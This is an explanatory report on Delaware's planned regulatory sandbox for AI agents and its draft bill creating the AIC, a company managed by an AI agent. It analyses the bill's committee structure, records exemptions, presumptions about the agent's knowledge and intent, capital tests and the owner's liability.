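# Delaware's planned regulatory sandbox for AI agents and the role of its AI Commission

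## The AI Commission and the 2025 resolution

Delaware is planning a regulatory sandbox for AI agents, software that carries out business tasks by itself. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which approved firms test a product under supervision while the state waives some of its rules for them. The programme is not open yet, and so far consists of a joint resolution and a draft bill. Governor Matt Meyer signed the resolution, House Joint Resolution 7 (HJR 7), on July 23, 2025. It ordered work on a framework for the sandbox. The 36-page draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would let participants form companies that an AI agent manages. It is dated June 2, 2026, and its sponsor line is blank. State Representative Cyndie Romer told the news site Spotlight Delaware (2026) in June that the General Assembly, Delaware's legislature,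 would not consider it until 2027. On November 19, Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) still described the law as proposed.

HJR 7 directed the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (the AI Commission) to design the framework with the Secretary of State, whose department keeps the state's register of companies. Lawmakers had created the AI Commission as an advisory body a year earlier.

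### Agents, sandboxes and Delaware companies

An AI agent (or "agentic AI") is software that makes decisions and takes actions towards set goals without routine human supervision. If someone asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT for a cheaper supplier, it provides a list of names and perhaps a draft email, and the person decides what to do next. An agent with access to the firm's accounts could compare the offers, place the order and pay the invoice. Sunita Chandrasekaran, a University of Delaware computer scientist and the AI Commission's vice chair, described the agent to Spotlight Delaware as the "doer". Kevin Bhimani, a software engineer on her team, listed possible failures, from emailing the wrong person to losing a whole database. An agent can do such damage because its work requires access that a chatbot usually does not need.

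A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement that temporarily exempts a firm from particular requirements while the regulator observes the results before writing permanent rules. Unlike a software sandbox, which isolates faulty code so that it can't harm anything outside, a regulatory sandbox generally involves tests with real customers and real money. Protection comes from the conditions of entry and the regulator's power to stop a test, so it depends heavily on who holds that power.

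Delaware's interest in the subject comes from its company law. A business can take Delaware as its legal home without an office or workers there, and Delaware law then governs how its owners and managers deal with one another, wherever they are. According to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*, the state had 2,287,728 registered entities at the end of 2025, compared with a population of about a million. About 1.65 million were limited liability companies (LLCs), a flexible kind of company whose owners are not personally liable for its debts merely because they own it. More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, have their legal home in Delaware. The Division listed the state's company statutes and its Court of Chancery, a specialist business court, among the attractions.

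Delaware collected $2.05 billion in the 2025 fiscal year from company taxes and fees, together with a smaller sum from filings on secured loans. According to Spotlight Delaware, companies provide about a third of all state revenue. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the Commission in June 2026 that any new kind of company that came out of the sandbox would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The state would therefore be supervising a test that it stands to earn money from if it succeeds. This is a reason to look closely at who would do the supervising, though not an argument against holding the test.

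### What the AI Commission can and cannot do

State Representative Krista Griffith, a Democrat, sponsored House Bill 333, which created the Commission. She had worked on a data privacy law and concluded that consumers did not understand how or where firms were collecting their data. She told Spotlight Delaware (2024) that because AI systems depend heavily on such data, the next step was "getting a handle on artificial intelligence". Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, the House on May 7, 2024 and the Senate on June 20, and Governor John Carney signed it on July 17, according to the Delaware AI Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

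The members met for the first time a week later, on July 24, and elected Griffith chair. Their agenda for the year already included safe spaces for testing uses of AI, apparently for state agencies rather than private companies.

The Commission's statute, the Delaware Code's *Delaware Artificial Intelligence (AI) Commission*, provides for 23 voting members. Twelve are officeholders or their designees, including the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state Supreme Court, the Secretary of State and the Chief Information Officer, who heads the Department of Technology and Information. The President Pro Tempore of the Senate and the Speaker of the House appoint four members each: one legislator from each party's caucus, one academic and one person from the private sector. The governor appoints the remaining three, including a lawyer with expertise in constitutional rights. (AGORA's unofficial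 copy of the 2024 bill, *Delaware H 333 (Artificial Intelligence Commission)* (2024), gives a total of 19 because it counts the twelve listed offices as eight.) Since May 2025, the Commission has also had a nonvoting seat for a high-school student.

The statute gives this body five tasks:

- to recommend legislative and executive action on AI to the General Assembly and the Chief Information Officer;
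- to develop and recommend guidelines for the use of AI in all three branches of state government;
- to encourage agencies to use AI where it would improve their services;
- to examine and recommend measures that keep citizens safe and protect their rights;
- to take an inventory of the generative AI that state bodies use, and identify the high-risk areas.

Apart from the inventory, the Commission's role is to advise and encourage. The statute does not let it license a company, waive a regulation, inspect a firm's records or impose a fine. Its official acts are findings and recommendations. If the quorum is based on the 23 voting seats, twelve members make a quorum and seven of them can approve a recommendation. Members serve without pay, the Chief Information Officer supplies the staff, and the Commission expires on July 17, 2034 unless lawmakers extend it.

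The Commission therefore could not open a sandbox on its own authority, but it could propose one. The first of its tasks is broad enough to cover a proposal about private companies, and a separate clause allows the governor, the Chief Information Officer or the General Assembly to refer further duties to it. HJR 7, which added to the Commission's work without changing its powers, appears to be such a referral.

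### House Joint Resolution 7

The resolution passed both chambers within five days of its introduction. Open States' *HJR 7* (2025) lists its introduction in the House on June 25, 2025. A House committee released it the same day, with one member in favour and three voting "on its merits", a Delaware formula for sending a measure to the floor without endorsing it. On June 26, the House adopted House Amendment 1 by voice vote and passed the resolution with 40 votes for, none against and one seat vacant. The Senate passed it on June 30 with all 21 members in favour, and Meyer signed the amended version.

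The Delaware Governor's Office's *Legislative Advisory #20* (2025) lists five sponsors: Representatives Griffith, Romer and Jeff Spiegelman and Senators Stephanie Hansen and Brian Pettyjohn. Spiegelman and Pettyjohn are Republicans and were the minority whips in their chambers; the other three are Democrats. The support was bipartisan, but the resolution required little of anyone. A vote to have a commission study a sandbox is weak evidence of how the same legislators would vote on exempting particular companies from particular laws.

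The title of the Delaware General Assembly's *House Joint Resolution 7* (2025) directs the Commission to work with the Secretary of State to create a regulatory sandbox framework for testing "innovative and novel technologies that utilize agentic artificial intelligence". The resolution calls only for a framework and does not itself admit any company to a test or exempt anyone from any requirement.

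According to the machine-written summary in *DE HJR7* (2025), a page on the legislation-tracking site BillTrack50, HJR 7 recognises that the use of AI is growing. It distinguishes generative AI, which creates content from existing data, from agentic AI, which can decide and act on its own to reach a goal. The resolution acknowledges that using agentic AI in corporate governance, the way owners, directors and managers run a company, brings gains in efficiency but also raises unsettled legal and ethical questions. The Commission had until January 2, 2026 to submit a written report of its findings and recommendations to the governor, legislative leaders and other offices.

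The governor's office described a broader plan than the resolution did. Its press release, Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), promised a testing ground across corporate governance, biotechnology, healthcare, chemicals and financial services. It also promised that the Commission would draft "comprehensive legislation" by January 2026, whereas the resolution required only a report, according to BillTrack50's summary. Meyer spoke of "launching the AI Sandbox Program", and the headline implies that the sandbox had already opened, but his office noted only near the end of the release that it "requires actual legislation to become reality".

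The bill missed its January deadline. When Griffith sent the Commission's annual report to the governor and legislators on December 22, 2025, a subcommittee was still planning to turn its ideas into potential draft legislation "in coming weeks". The draft that became public is dated five months after the deadline.

Spiegelman supported the resolution for a different reason than the governor. In the same release, he said he hoped success with AI would encourage the use of sandboxes in other Delaware industries. Sandboxes appealed to him as a general way to ease regulation, with AI as the first trial.

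### The Commission's meeting of July 2025

On July 25, two days after the signing, the Commission approved the work on a framework at its quarterly meeting. GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* reported the discussion. Under the statute, the approval in that headline can only have meant approval to design and recommend a sandbox.

Griffith's account at the meeting partly reconciles the resolution with the press release. She said the framework "ultimately could be used in a variety of sectors", but corporate governance would come first because so many corporations have their home in Delaware. Healthcare and biotechnology, which the governor's announcement mentioned, were thus a possibility for later.

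As an example, Patibanda-Sanchez said that an agent able to decide and act might raise money or buy companies. It probably could not start an LLC, though, because Delaware's procedures have various "human touches" built into them. She asked whether the state should change that and let an agent form a company, and what businesses would gain in efficiency if it did. She did not answer, telling the members, "We've realized that we have way more questions than any kind of answer."

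Her question is hard because software is not a legal person. An agent could surely file the papers for an LLC, but a company it had set up for itself might have nobody to put in money, answer a lawsuit or shut it down. The June 2026 draft avoids this problem by having an existing Delaware entity form the company and remain its sole owner, while the agent manages it.

All the members GovTech quoted were enthusiastic about the plan. Patrick Callahan, a former technology entrepreneur who later became chair of the subcommittee on the sandbox, argued that agents would be "tested, observed and approved" with regulators and the public involved from the start. Molly DiBianca saw it as a way for a small state to compete. Patibanda-Sanchez granted that the idea was "a little scary sometimes" but thought Delaware was the right place for it.

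### Was Delaware first?

The governor's office made a fairly careful claim, calling Delaware "one of the first states in the country" to commit to such an approach. Others dropped the qualifier. *Delaware Launches AI Sandbox Initiative to Lead in Responsible Tech Innovation* (Werner, 2025) described a "first-of-its-kind" programme that Delaware "has launched". Both claims are wrong if they refer to AI sandboxes in general.

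Utah and Texas had both passed legislation by the time Delaware ordered a study. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect more than a year earlier, in May 2024. It created a state office that can sign agreements with companies in different industries, easing specific rules for them while they try out an AI product. Utah has since moved on to real tests, including 2026 pilots in which AI software handles patients' prescriptions. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in June 2025, only a month before Delaware acted. That law took effect on January 1, 2026, and includes a sandbox in which companies can test many kinds of AI systems for up to 36 months.

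Delaware's planned sandbox can still be called "one of the first," since few states had pursued one by July 2025. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for instance, added rules against discrimination by "high risk" systems, whereas a sandbox suspends rules.

A narrower claim is more plausible, that Delaware may well have been the first state to order a sandbox built around the question of who, or what, may manage a company. Utah and Texas built general programmes for AI products. Hansen came closest to making this narrower claim when she said that the framework "will allow us to test the use of agentic AI in corporate governance", ahead of other states. But she was speaking of the future, and by early December 2026 Delaware still had no law under which such a test could begin.

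## How the draft bill was written and how the sandbox would work

After HJR 7 passed, the AI Commission formed a Sandbox Subcommittee and put Callahan in charge. The Delaware AI Commission's web page *Subcommittees* lists fifteen members, including three legislators (Griffith, Romer and Pettyjohn) and a representative of the Attorney General's office. Another member, Travis Laster, is a judge on the Court of Chancery. He might later hear cases under the draft, which would send every dispute over a test's transactions to that court. The Commission's *About Delaware’s AI Commission* lists an hour-long public meeting of the subcommittee on October 1, 2025.

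By December, Patibanda-Sanchez had formed a second group to investigate a possible structure for the sandbox. The Delaware AI Commission's annual report of December 22 does not name the group's members. The subcommittee was to turn the group's ideas into a draft bill, so much of the structure seems to have come from the Secretary's side.

The same report confirmed that the subcommittee was working on corporate governance. This narrowed the legal question but hardly limited the industries involved, since the draft would let an AI agent manage a company in almost any line of business. Eleven days before HJR 7's January deadline, the annual report had one paragraph on the sandbox and no findings.

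Spotlight Delaware reported that it is unclear whether any large company or lobbying group asked for the plan. In April 2026, the billionaire Mark Cuban posted on X that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Governor Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative. The draft bill has no provision on stablecoins.

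John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger, was the bill's principal drafter. The subcommittee proposed the draft in June 2026. At a meeting that month, Callahan argued that AI agents were already in use and said the investment bank Morgan Stanley was giving them access to stock trading platforms. Nobody is clearly accountable when agents' transactions go wrong, which he called a problem for "ordinary Delawareans and counterparties on the other side of those transactions".

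Callahan is probably right that agents will transact whether or not Delaware acts. But Morgan Stanley is an odd example of missing accountability, since a regulated bank runs the platform and presumably knows whose agents are on it. Accountability is more likely to be missing when an agent has no visible owner, and a voluntary sandbox would not reach an owner who preferred to stay hidden. It could give willing firms a legal form and lawmakers some evidence. Patibanda-Sanchez told the Commission in June that she hoped to make the AIC part of the state's permanent law if the sandbox tests went well.

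The bill would need three-fifths of all members in each chamber, or 25 votes in the House and 13 in the Senate, because it imposes a tax and fees.

### One applicant's path

Chapter 80 of the Delaware General Assembly's draft sets up the sandbox. Suppose a Delaware LLC that sells packaging to manufacturers wants an AI agent to run a new branch of the business, finding customers, setting prices and signing contracts. The LLC can apply because it is an entity organised under Delaware law, but an individual cannot. If the LLC is admitted, it must form and wholly own an AIC, the new kind of company that the agent would manage.

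To apply, the LLC must disclose any convictions, civil judgments and investigations involving itself or its key staff. It must describe the benefit to the public, the risks to counterparties and to everyone else, and its plans for keeping data secure. Its testing plan must include estimated dates for entering and leaving the market. It must also submit separate wind-down plans for a test that ends on schedule, one that the LLC abandons early and one that the state stops. The last of these must include emergency measures for halting the agent. The LLC must also prove that it and the AIC have enough capital, swear that it is technically able to terminate the agent, and pay a fee that roughly covers the programme's costs. It would have to apply separately for each innovation.

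The form also asks for a list of every Delaware statute, regulation or licensing requirement from which the LLC wants an exemption. Callahan and another subcommittee member, Allan Kyle, told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee which rules applicants would want waived. "We'll find out when people apply," Callahan said. Easing rules is normally the point of a regulatory sandbox, but Zeberkiewicz named a different incentive, the chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. The waivers may therefore matter less to applicants than the new company form.

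The Sandbox Administrator, who is the Secretary of State or a designee, has 10 business days from filing to check the application, consult the agencies concerned and make a recommendation. The Sandbox Committee, a new body with the final say, has 30 calendar days from filing to decide. It can extend its deadline once by up to 30 days, and it can agree with the applicant on an extension of up to 60 days. It is unclear whether the committee can use both extensions. If it can, a decision might take 120 days.

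If the packaging firm wants an exemption from a licensing rule, the Administrator must ask the agency that enforces the rule whether it approves. A refusal binds both the Administrator and the Committee, so the agencies have more power than the word "consult" suggests. The draft does not expressly say what happens if an agency fails to answer within the 10 business days, but silence is presumably not approval, so the rule would seem to stay in force. The Committee may grant fewer waivers than the applicant requested but never more, and its order must name each waiver it grants.

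Regardless of the agencies' views, participants would remain subject to all of Delaware's criminal and consumer protection laws, its data-breach law and the liability rules for AICs. They would have no immunity from civil damages. Federal law would also apply, since a state cannot waive it.

The standard for admission is fairly narrow. The Committee must decide whether the applicant understands its innovation and has a sufficient plan to test, monitor and end it while protecting counterparties if it fails. The form covers public benefit and risks to outsiders, but the Committee has no express duty to weigh them. The definition of an innovation is also loose, covering a novel use of an AI agent in business "to provide a benefit or otherwise".

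Banking is the only lawful business that the draft prohibits for an AIC. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" and added that he did not believe a company would do that. Such a plant would need federal approval anyway. For less regulated risks, much would depend on the Committee's judgment.

### Running and ending a test

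Once the packaging firm has formed its AIC, the Administrator issues a registration number, and the firm then has 24 months to complete its test. Before the AIC interacts with a customer, it must disclose who is behind the test, the registration number, the liability shield, the expected end date and where to complain. It must also state that Delaware does not endorse the innovation, and warn that customers who go ahead agree to take any dispute to the Court of Chancery, where there is no jury.

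No item on the list requires the AIC to state outright that an AI agent manages it. A customer would have to infer this from the company's name, which must include "AIC" or the full phrase. The Committee could add this requirement, because it may require further disclosures.

The AIC may test its innovation only with counterparties, which the draft defines as entities. These include companies, partnerships and government bodies, but not individuals. The packaging business would qualify because its customers are manufacturers. Quinn described Andon Market, a San Francisco store that opened in April 2026, where an AI agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the staff. In Delaware's sandbox, such a store could not sell to individual shoppers, and it is unclear whether it could hire staff, since employees are also individuals.

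The text therefore does not provide for tests on individual consumers. This makes the potential harm much smaller, but it also weakens Callahan's case for the sandbox, because the "ordinary Delawareans" he wanted to protect would not be parties to the transactions. They could still be harmed, for example if the agent leaked their personal data.

During the test, the firm must report adverse events promptly and give the Administrator records for audit on request. It must keep those records for at least two years after it leaves the programme. If the innovation fails early, the firm must report what it did to ensure that counterparties were not harmed. It must also file periodic reports, whose content and timing the Committee would set later by rule.

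The Administrator could suspend or expel the firm immediately and order its AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the firm had broken the law or was about to, or if its conduct were "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents". The Secretary and the head of Norm Ai, the state's private partner, describe a narrower power in their public account, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). There, officials could suspend an AIC or revoke its authorisation themselves but would ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve it.

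An expelled firm could appeal to the Sandbox Committee, whose decision would be final. The Secretary of State chairs the Committee, and no clause requires the Secretary to step aside when the Committee reviews the Secretary's own order.

A firm that reaches the end of its test period has up to 60 days to wind down if it gave notice at least 30 days before the end. Without that notice, it must stop as soon as the period ends. If any duties outlast the test, such as a supply contract with a year left to run, the firm must keep fulfilling them or find someone else who will.

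### Who holds the ten votes

The draft bill gives the Sandbox Committee ten voting members. Four are the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission, or their designees. The governor appoints two Delaware lawyers and two people with experience in AI. The Secretary of State appoints the other two, for whom the draft sets no qualifications. Four legislators, one from each party's caucus in each chamber, sit on the Committee without a vote.

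Any official action needs six votes. The governor's four appointees, the Secretary and the Secretary's two appointees hold seven. Under Delaware's constitution, the governor also appoints the Secretary, with the Senate's consent. If those seven members voted together, they could admit a company over the objections of the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the Commission's chair. They might not always agree, but the governor's four appointees and the Secretary's two serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them and could lose their seats over a vote.

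The AI Commission's subcommittee spent months on the draft, but the Commission itself would have no part in running the programme, and its chair would have only one of ten votes. Under the Delaware Code, the Commission's members elect their chair, so the chair would not owe the seat to the governor. If Griffith were still chair, she would be the only legislator with a vote. In an announcement in Delaware News, the governor had promised an oversight structure that included leaders from the legislature, but had not specified whether they would vote.

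The Secretary would have by far the largest role, vetting applications, chairing the Committee that decides on them, choosing two of its members and suspending participants. There is a practical case for this, since the Department of State knows company formation well and somebody has to be able to stop a misbehaving agent the same day. But it also gives control of the programme to an official whose department would gain if the AIC succeeded.

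### The calendar

The programme would open six months after enactment, or sooner if the Administrator published a notice, and would last 30 months. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless lawmakers extended it. The table shows the dates for a hypothetical enactment on July 1, 2027.

| | Programme opens at once | Programme opens after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
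| Last registration that allows a full 24-month test | January 1, 2028 | July 1, 2028 |
| Programme ends | January 1, 2030 | July 1, 2030 |
| Act expires | July 1, 2030 | July 1, 2030 |
| Latest date for the final report | July 1, 2030 | January 1, 2031 |

Assuming tests must end when the programme does, only firms that got their registration number in the first six months could test for the full 24 months. They would need to apply within about five months of the opening if the decision took 30 days, or within about two months if the Committee took 120 days. A firm that registered a year after the opening could test for 18 months at most.

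The final report is due within six months of the end of the last test. If the last test ran until the programme closed, the deadline would fall after the Act expired, unless the programme had opened immediately. The legal duty to write the report might by then have lapsed. Interim reports are optional. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that the 30-month limit would leave lawmakers "a full record" to decide what to do next, but on these dates lawmakers might have to decide on an extension without one. Moving the expiry date to 42 months would fix the problem.

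### Public records and the courts

The draft would also exempt the records that participants submit, including applications and periodic reports, from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to inspect government records. A rival of the packaging firm could not use the state's files to find out what the firm had promised or what had gone wrong. Quinn wrote that the exemption raises questions about transparency and accountability. Committee members would have to keep the records confidential too. This apparently includes the four legislators, who then could not show the records to colleagues voting on an extension.

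Other clauses exempt the programme from the Administrative Procedures Act, which governs how Delaware agencies make rules and decide cases and lets courts review the results. The Committee could adopt rules without following the Act's procedures. A firm it rejected or expelled could not appeal to a court, nor could a resident who thought it had waived the wrong law, though a court might still hear a constitutional claim.

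Callahan promised in July 2025 that the public would be involved from the start, but the draft would give the public little role beyond reading what the Committee publishes.

Some secrecy is defensible because applications would describe how an agent works and how much money backs it, and firms might not apply if competitors could request that information. Lawsuits over each refusal could also take up much of a 30-month programme. But Delaware's records law already protects trade secrets and confidential financial information, so it is not obvious why reports of failures also need a blanket exemption.

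Several checks would remain. The Administrator could audit participants and share their records with other state agencies, federal and foreign regulators, and the State Auditor or Inspector General. A grand jury could subpoena the records. Each AIC's certificate of formation would be on the public register with its owner's name and its purpose, so outsiders could learn who was taking part. The Committee's orders naming the waived laws are arguably its own records and therefore open to request, though it would have no duty to publish them. The final report would be public, except for anything other laws keep confidential.

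Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez defended the safeguards as "real protections", citing admission by committee, the disclosures and the power to suspend, and wrote that the aim was to test such commerce "in daylight, under supervision". Officials would be able to see a great deal, but their article does not mention the records exemption or the bar on appeals. The Department of State declined to answer WHYY's questions about the proposal, according to *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, published on September 30, 2026.

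## The proposed company managed by an AI agent

Chapter 81 of the Delaware General Assembly's draft sets out who may own an AIC, how the agent runs it, and who pays when the agent causes a loss. For now, an AIC could exist only inside the sandbox, because Chapter 81 is subject to Chapter 80 and would expire with it. Even so, much of Chapter 81 looks like permanent company law. It lets an individual own an AIC, although only entities can apply to the sandbox, and it gives each AIC perpetual existence unless other state law limits it. If AICs outlive the sandbox, as Patibanda-Sanchez hopes, lawmakers could keep most of the text.

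### One owner and an AI manager

An AIC has exactly one owner, called the member, which must be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. One AIC cannot own another. The packaging firm from the earlier example would form its AIC by filing a public certificate that names the firm, states that an AI agent manages the business, and includes a "reasonably detailed" statement of purpose. The AIC can act only within that purpose, which may be any lawful business except banking. The firm can amend the statement at any time, but during a test the AIC must also stay within the application that the Sandbox Committee approved.

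A separate operating agreement governs relations between the firm and its AIC, and must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training. The firm can retrain the agent without amending the agreement as long as the summary stays correct, so a vague summary would rarely need changing. The draft does not require anyone to file this agreement with the state.

The agent then manages the business and must document any action it takes in a signed record. An electronic symbol or process attached to a file counts as a signature. The draft does not define "action", so it is unclear whether the agent must record every price check or only the final contract. An agent that deals with forty suppliers might take thousands of small steps in an hour. The agent also does not have to record its reasons. The sandbox rules partly make up for these gaps by requiring participants to keep records that include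 the agent's inputs and outputs, which an investigator could examine even if the signed records lacked detail.

Zeberkiewicz, the drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that agents could do almost anything a company does, including filing and defending lawsuits. But one clause allows only the member to bring an action in the AIC's name to enforce the AIC's rights. Read literally, this would prevent the agent from suing a customer over an unpaid invoice. The drafters may have had a narrower kind of lawsuit in mind, but the wording does not include that limit.

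The same clause weakens another safeguard. The member owes the AIC fiduciary duties of loyalty and care, so it must put the company's interests ahead of its own and act with reasonable care. If only the member can sue on the AIC's behalf, the member would have to sue itself over a breach of these duties.

If the agent stops working or the firm removes it, the firm must run the business itself and designate a new agent within 30 days.

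### What the agent knows and intends

Many legal claims depend on state of mind. To prove fraud, a victim generally has to show that the speaker knew a statement was false and meant the victim to rely on it. Suppose the packaging agent assures a food manufacturer that a plastic film is safe for hot food, but a test report in the agent's files shows that it is not. The AIC's lawyer could argue that nobody knew the statement was false, because no human had read the report and a program does not know things.

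A related difficulty is holding the company responsible for what its agent does. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, points out that an employer is liable for an employee's actions only if the employee has committed a tort (a civil wrong, such as negligence). A court could apply the same rule to the owner of an AI agent only if it could call the agent's behaviour a tort.

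The draft avoids part of this problem with two presumptions. It presumes that an agent and its AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an "ordinarily prudent individual" could reasonably have foreseen. The food manufacturer would only need to show that the report was in the agent's files, without bringing in experts to argue over whether a language model has beliefs.

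This seems a sensible way to avoid a question that no court is equipped to settle. But "can derive" is broad, since a model trained on much of the world's published text can derive many facts that played no part in the decision at issue. The draft also does not explain how an AIC could rebut the presumption. The test for intent has a different weakness, because it judges software by human foresight. LawAI warns that mapping AI actions onto human ones may hide significant differences. An agent might predict a harm that no prudent person would have foreseen, and the presumption of intent would not cover it.

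Both presumptions apply to the agent, and the one about knowledge also applies to the AIC. Neither mentions the member.

### How an AIC differs from other companies

An ordinary Delaware LLC needs no minimum capital and can have one or more owners, who can arrange its management largely as they like. An owner can already give an AI agent the passwords and let it run the business. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez recall a 2023 essay in *Science* in which Nay argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Corporations are less flexible because Delaware requires their directors to be natural persons, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (March 2026).

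AI-run businesses are therefore already possible. The AIC would make the agent the company's official manager and impose conditions that an LLC's owner does not face, such as the signed records and a capital requirement.

Quinn notes that several states also have laws for businesses governed through blockchain software. Wyoming's 2021 law, for example, covers LLCs that run partly or wholly on smart contracts, which are programs on a shared digital ledger that carry out a transaction once set conditions are met. A smart contract might release a payment when 60% of the members vote for it. Members can read its rules in advance, whereas an AI agent decides for itself whom to pay and how much. The AIC law therefore has to deal with questions of knowledge, intent and bad judgment, which hardly arise for a program that only counts votes.

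### The capital test and a $2 million loss

The draft ties much of the owner's protection to whether the AIC is "adequately capitalized". On any given day, the AIC must meet all five parts of the test:

- it can continue as a going concern, meaning that it is able to stay in business;
- it has sufficient capital for the businesses it is engaged in;
- it can pay its debts as they fall due in the ordinary course;
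- its total assets exceed its total liabilities plus the minimum capital amount, counting contingent liabilities, which are debts that it will owe only if some future event occurs;
- its cash and cash equivalents, such as securities that mature within three months, at least equal the minimum capital amount.

The Secretary of State determines the minimum capital amount. The draft gives no figure and no method for choosing one.

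In an invented example, the Secretary has set the minimum at $250,000. The packaging firm's AIC has liabilities of $400,000 and assets of $700,000, of which $260,000 is cash. It passes both numerical tests, since its assets exceed its liabilities plus the minimum ($650,000) and its cash exceeds the minimum. It also passes the other three tests, which are matters of judgment. The agent then makes an honest but careless mistake, recommending the wrong film to a food manufacturer, which loses $2 million of stock and wins a judgment for that amount.

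The AIC now owes $2.4 million and has assets worth $700,000. If they sell for that much and all the creditors rank equally, each gets about 29 cents on the dollar. The manufacturer would recover about $583,000 and lose the other $1.4 million. If the older creditors hold security over the assets and collect in full, only $300,000 is left for the manufacturer.

If the AIC had instead paid a bill that morning and held $240,000 in cash, with its other figures unchanged, it would have failed the test by $10,000.

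| | Cash of $260,000 | Cash of $240,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adequately capitalized? | Yes | No |
| AIC's own assets | Open to creditors | Open to creditors |
| Claim that the AIC was merely the firm's instrument or agent | Barred | Allowed, but the manufacturer must prove it |
| Claim based on fraud, a willful violation or business outside the stated purpose | Allowed | Allowed |
| Claim based on the firm's own negligence | Allowed | Allowed |

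The extra $10,000 could therefore determine whether the manufacturer has any chance of recovering the missing $1.4 million by arguing that the firm controlled the AIC. The test applies at the time of the agent's act. Because a company's cash balance can change by the hour, lawyers would have to reconstruct the accounts for that moment.

### When the owner has to pay

The liability shield in Section 81-303 starts with a rule much like an LLC's. The AIC's debts are its own, and the member does not owe them "solely by reason of being or acting as a member". This rule has no capital test, so it would protect the packaging firm even on the day when the AIC had only $240,000.

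As an additional protection, the draft bars claims that rest solely on either of two legal theories if the AIC was adequately capitalized when the agent acted. Under the first, piercing the corporate veil, courts sometimes make an owner pay because the company was a mere instrument with no real independence. Under the second, agency law, people are responsible for what others do on their behalf and under their control. If the AIC was not adequately capitalized, the manufacturer can make these arguments but still has to win them.

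Under the text, a shortage of capital only removes an obstacle to holding the member liable for the company's debts. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe this more loosely, saying the member is shielded "except where it fails to capitalize the company" or uses it for fraud or willful lawbreaking. That wording suggests a shortage of capital is enough to make the member liable.

The additional protection is worth more to the owner of an AIC than to most LLC owners. An AIC's single owner picks the AI manager, can change its training and must be able to switch it off, so few companies look more like their owner's instrument. The draft therefore bars the arguments that would fit an AIC best, provided the owner has put in enough money.

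Some conduct makes the member liable even if the AIC has plenty of capital. One ground is that the member "used" the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft defines "willful" broadly, to include cases where the person committing the violation should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. If the AIC counts as that person, the presumption about its knowledge could make almost any breach willful. The member must still have "used" the AIC to commit the violation, which suggests some purpose of the member's own. A firm whose agent broke the law unprompted would rely heavily on that reading.

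The member is also liable if it caused or allowed the AIC to do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose. If the packaging agent began leasing out warehouse space and the firm ignored the records showing this, the firm could be liable. This gives owners good reason to read the log and to write the purpose as broadly as the Secretary's office will accept.

The $2 million mistake falls outside these exceptions because the agent was honest and was selling packaging. The manufacturer's best claim might be against the firm for its own carelessness. Chapter 81 does not prevent other laws from holding members liable for their own conduct. If the firm had connected the agent to an outdated product list, the manufacturer could sue the firm for negligence regardless of how much cash the AIC held.

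### Does the duty to add capital undo the shield?

Sections 81-402 and 81-403 create a more serious problem for the owner. The member must keep adding capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor may enforce this duty on the AIC's behalf. After the judgment, the AIC has liabilities of $2.4 million. It would need more than $2.65 million in assets to cover these and the minimum capital, but it has $700,000. On a literal reading, the packaging firm must pay in more than $1.95 million, enough for the AIC to pay every creditor in full.

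Owners of ordinary LLCs owe only what they have promised to contribute. Laster (2026), whose subcommittee had worked on the draft, considered such a promise in *Hassanein v. NTO Fund I*. A company's manager had agreed in writing to contribute enough to repay a loan of about $1.9 million from a friend. He allegedly never did, and Laster let the friend's claim as a creditor go ahead. The LLC statute lets members agree to release one another from such a promise, but a creditor who reasonably relied on it may still enforce it. An AIC's member would owe the money by statute, without having promised any particular sum, and the AIC's operating agreement could not take away the creditors' right.

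There are good arguments that the drafters did not intend this result. Section 81-303 provides that the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". For certain claims against a dissolved AIC, another clause limits the member's liability to the assets it received after the dissolution. And if the member had to cover every loss, the detailed rules on when it is liable would be largely unnecessary.

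A creditor could answer that the top-up is the member's own debt to the AIC, so a rule about the AIC's debts does not cover it. The words "by way of contribution or otherwise" also appear in the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted. The drafters may have carried them over without considering how they would interact with a duty to contribute.

A court could take a middle course and make the member restore only the shortfall that existed before the accident. The member would then owe nothing in the first version of the example and $10,000 in the second. This is probably closest to what the drafters wanted, but the text contains no such limit. The member might also try to avoid paying by dissolving the AIC the day after the loss, and the draft does not settle whether the duty would survive.

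The indemnity clause makes the position odder still. It requires an AIC to reimburse its member for amounts the member incurs because of its status, except for breaches of fiduciary duty and improper payouts, but it has no express exception for overdue capital. On a literal reading, a member that lost a creditor's suit and paid could ask for the money back, which would leave the AIC short again. A court would surely refuse, but the drafters still need to reconcile the clause with the capital requirement.

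### The legal critics

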